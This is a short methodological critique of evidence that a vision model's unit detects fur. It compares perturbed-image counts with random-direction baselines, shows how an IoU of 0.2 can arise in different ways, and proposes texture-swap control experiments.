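- Fur appears in 150 of the unit's 200 perturbed images.
- For the median random direction, it appears in 110 of 200.
- On a second dataset, it appears in 90 of the unit's 200 images.
- On held-out inputs, the IoU between fur and the unit's activation is 0.2.

The 150 images are good evidence that fur recurs. But the median random direction also produces fur in more than half of its images, so the method or the starting photographs probably cause much of the recurrence.

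We can't tell from the median whether the unit's extra 40 images are unusual. If the scores of random directions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, fewer than 1% of them reach 150. If the standard deviation is 30, about 9% do, and we would expect about 370 such scores by chance among 4,096 units. Computing the median required a score for each random direction, so the paper should also report how many reached 150. It should also explain how the researchers chose the unit, and whether they chose fur before or after seeing the 200 images.

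The drop from 150 to 90 is far too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret without controls on the second dataset. The 110 random-direction images from the first dataset are not a valid baseline for the 90, because the second dataset may contain fewer animals. Random directions might then produce fur in only 50 of its images, which would still leave the unit 40 ahead. If they instead produced it in 95, the unit would have no advantage on that dataset.

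An IoU of 0.2 means that "fur" is a poor description of when the unit is active, but there are several ways to get this number. With 10,000 held-out inputs, any of these would do it:

| Inputs that activate the unit | Inputs with fur | Inputs with both | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2,000 | 400 | The unit responds only to some kinds of fur |
| 2,000 | 400 | 400 | The unit responds to fur and to much else |
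| 3,333 | 3,333 | 1,111 | Fur and the activation are unrelated |

In the last row, a third of all inputs activate the unit and a third have fur, so about a ninth would meet both conditions by chance. The paper should therefore report the three counts as well as the IoU.

The audit supports the claim that, on the first dataset, fur appears in 150 of this method's 200 images for the unit and in 110 of 200 for the median random direction. It does not support "the unit detects fur" or "fur predicts the unit's activation". Claiming that "fur recurs more for this unit than for random directions" would require the scores of the individual directions. The results are still consistent with the unit responding to fur, which could be one of several things that activate it.

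Once the paper has reported the missing counts, the next experiment should add fur to some photographs from both datasets and remove it from others. Running the random directions on the second dataset would also be useful, but it could only strengthen the claim that fur recurs. As a control, the researcher could add another fine texture, such as carpet or grass, in the same places. If fur raises the activation and the other textures don't, the researcher can write that the unit responds to fur, and then look for whatever else activates it. If carpet and grass raise it just as much, "fine texture" is a better hypothesis, and the researcher will have to test it on new images. If no edit has any effect, even on photographs where the unit is already moderately active, the fur in the 150 images probably appeared alongside something else that the unit responds to.
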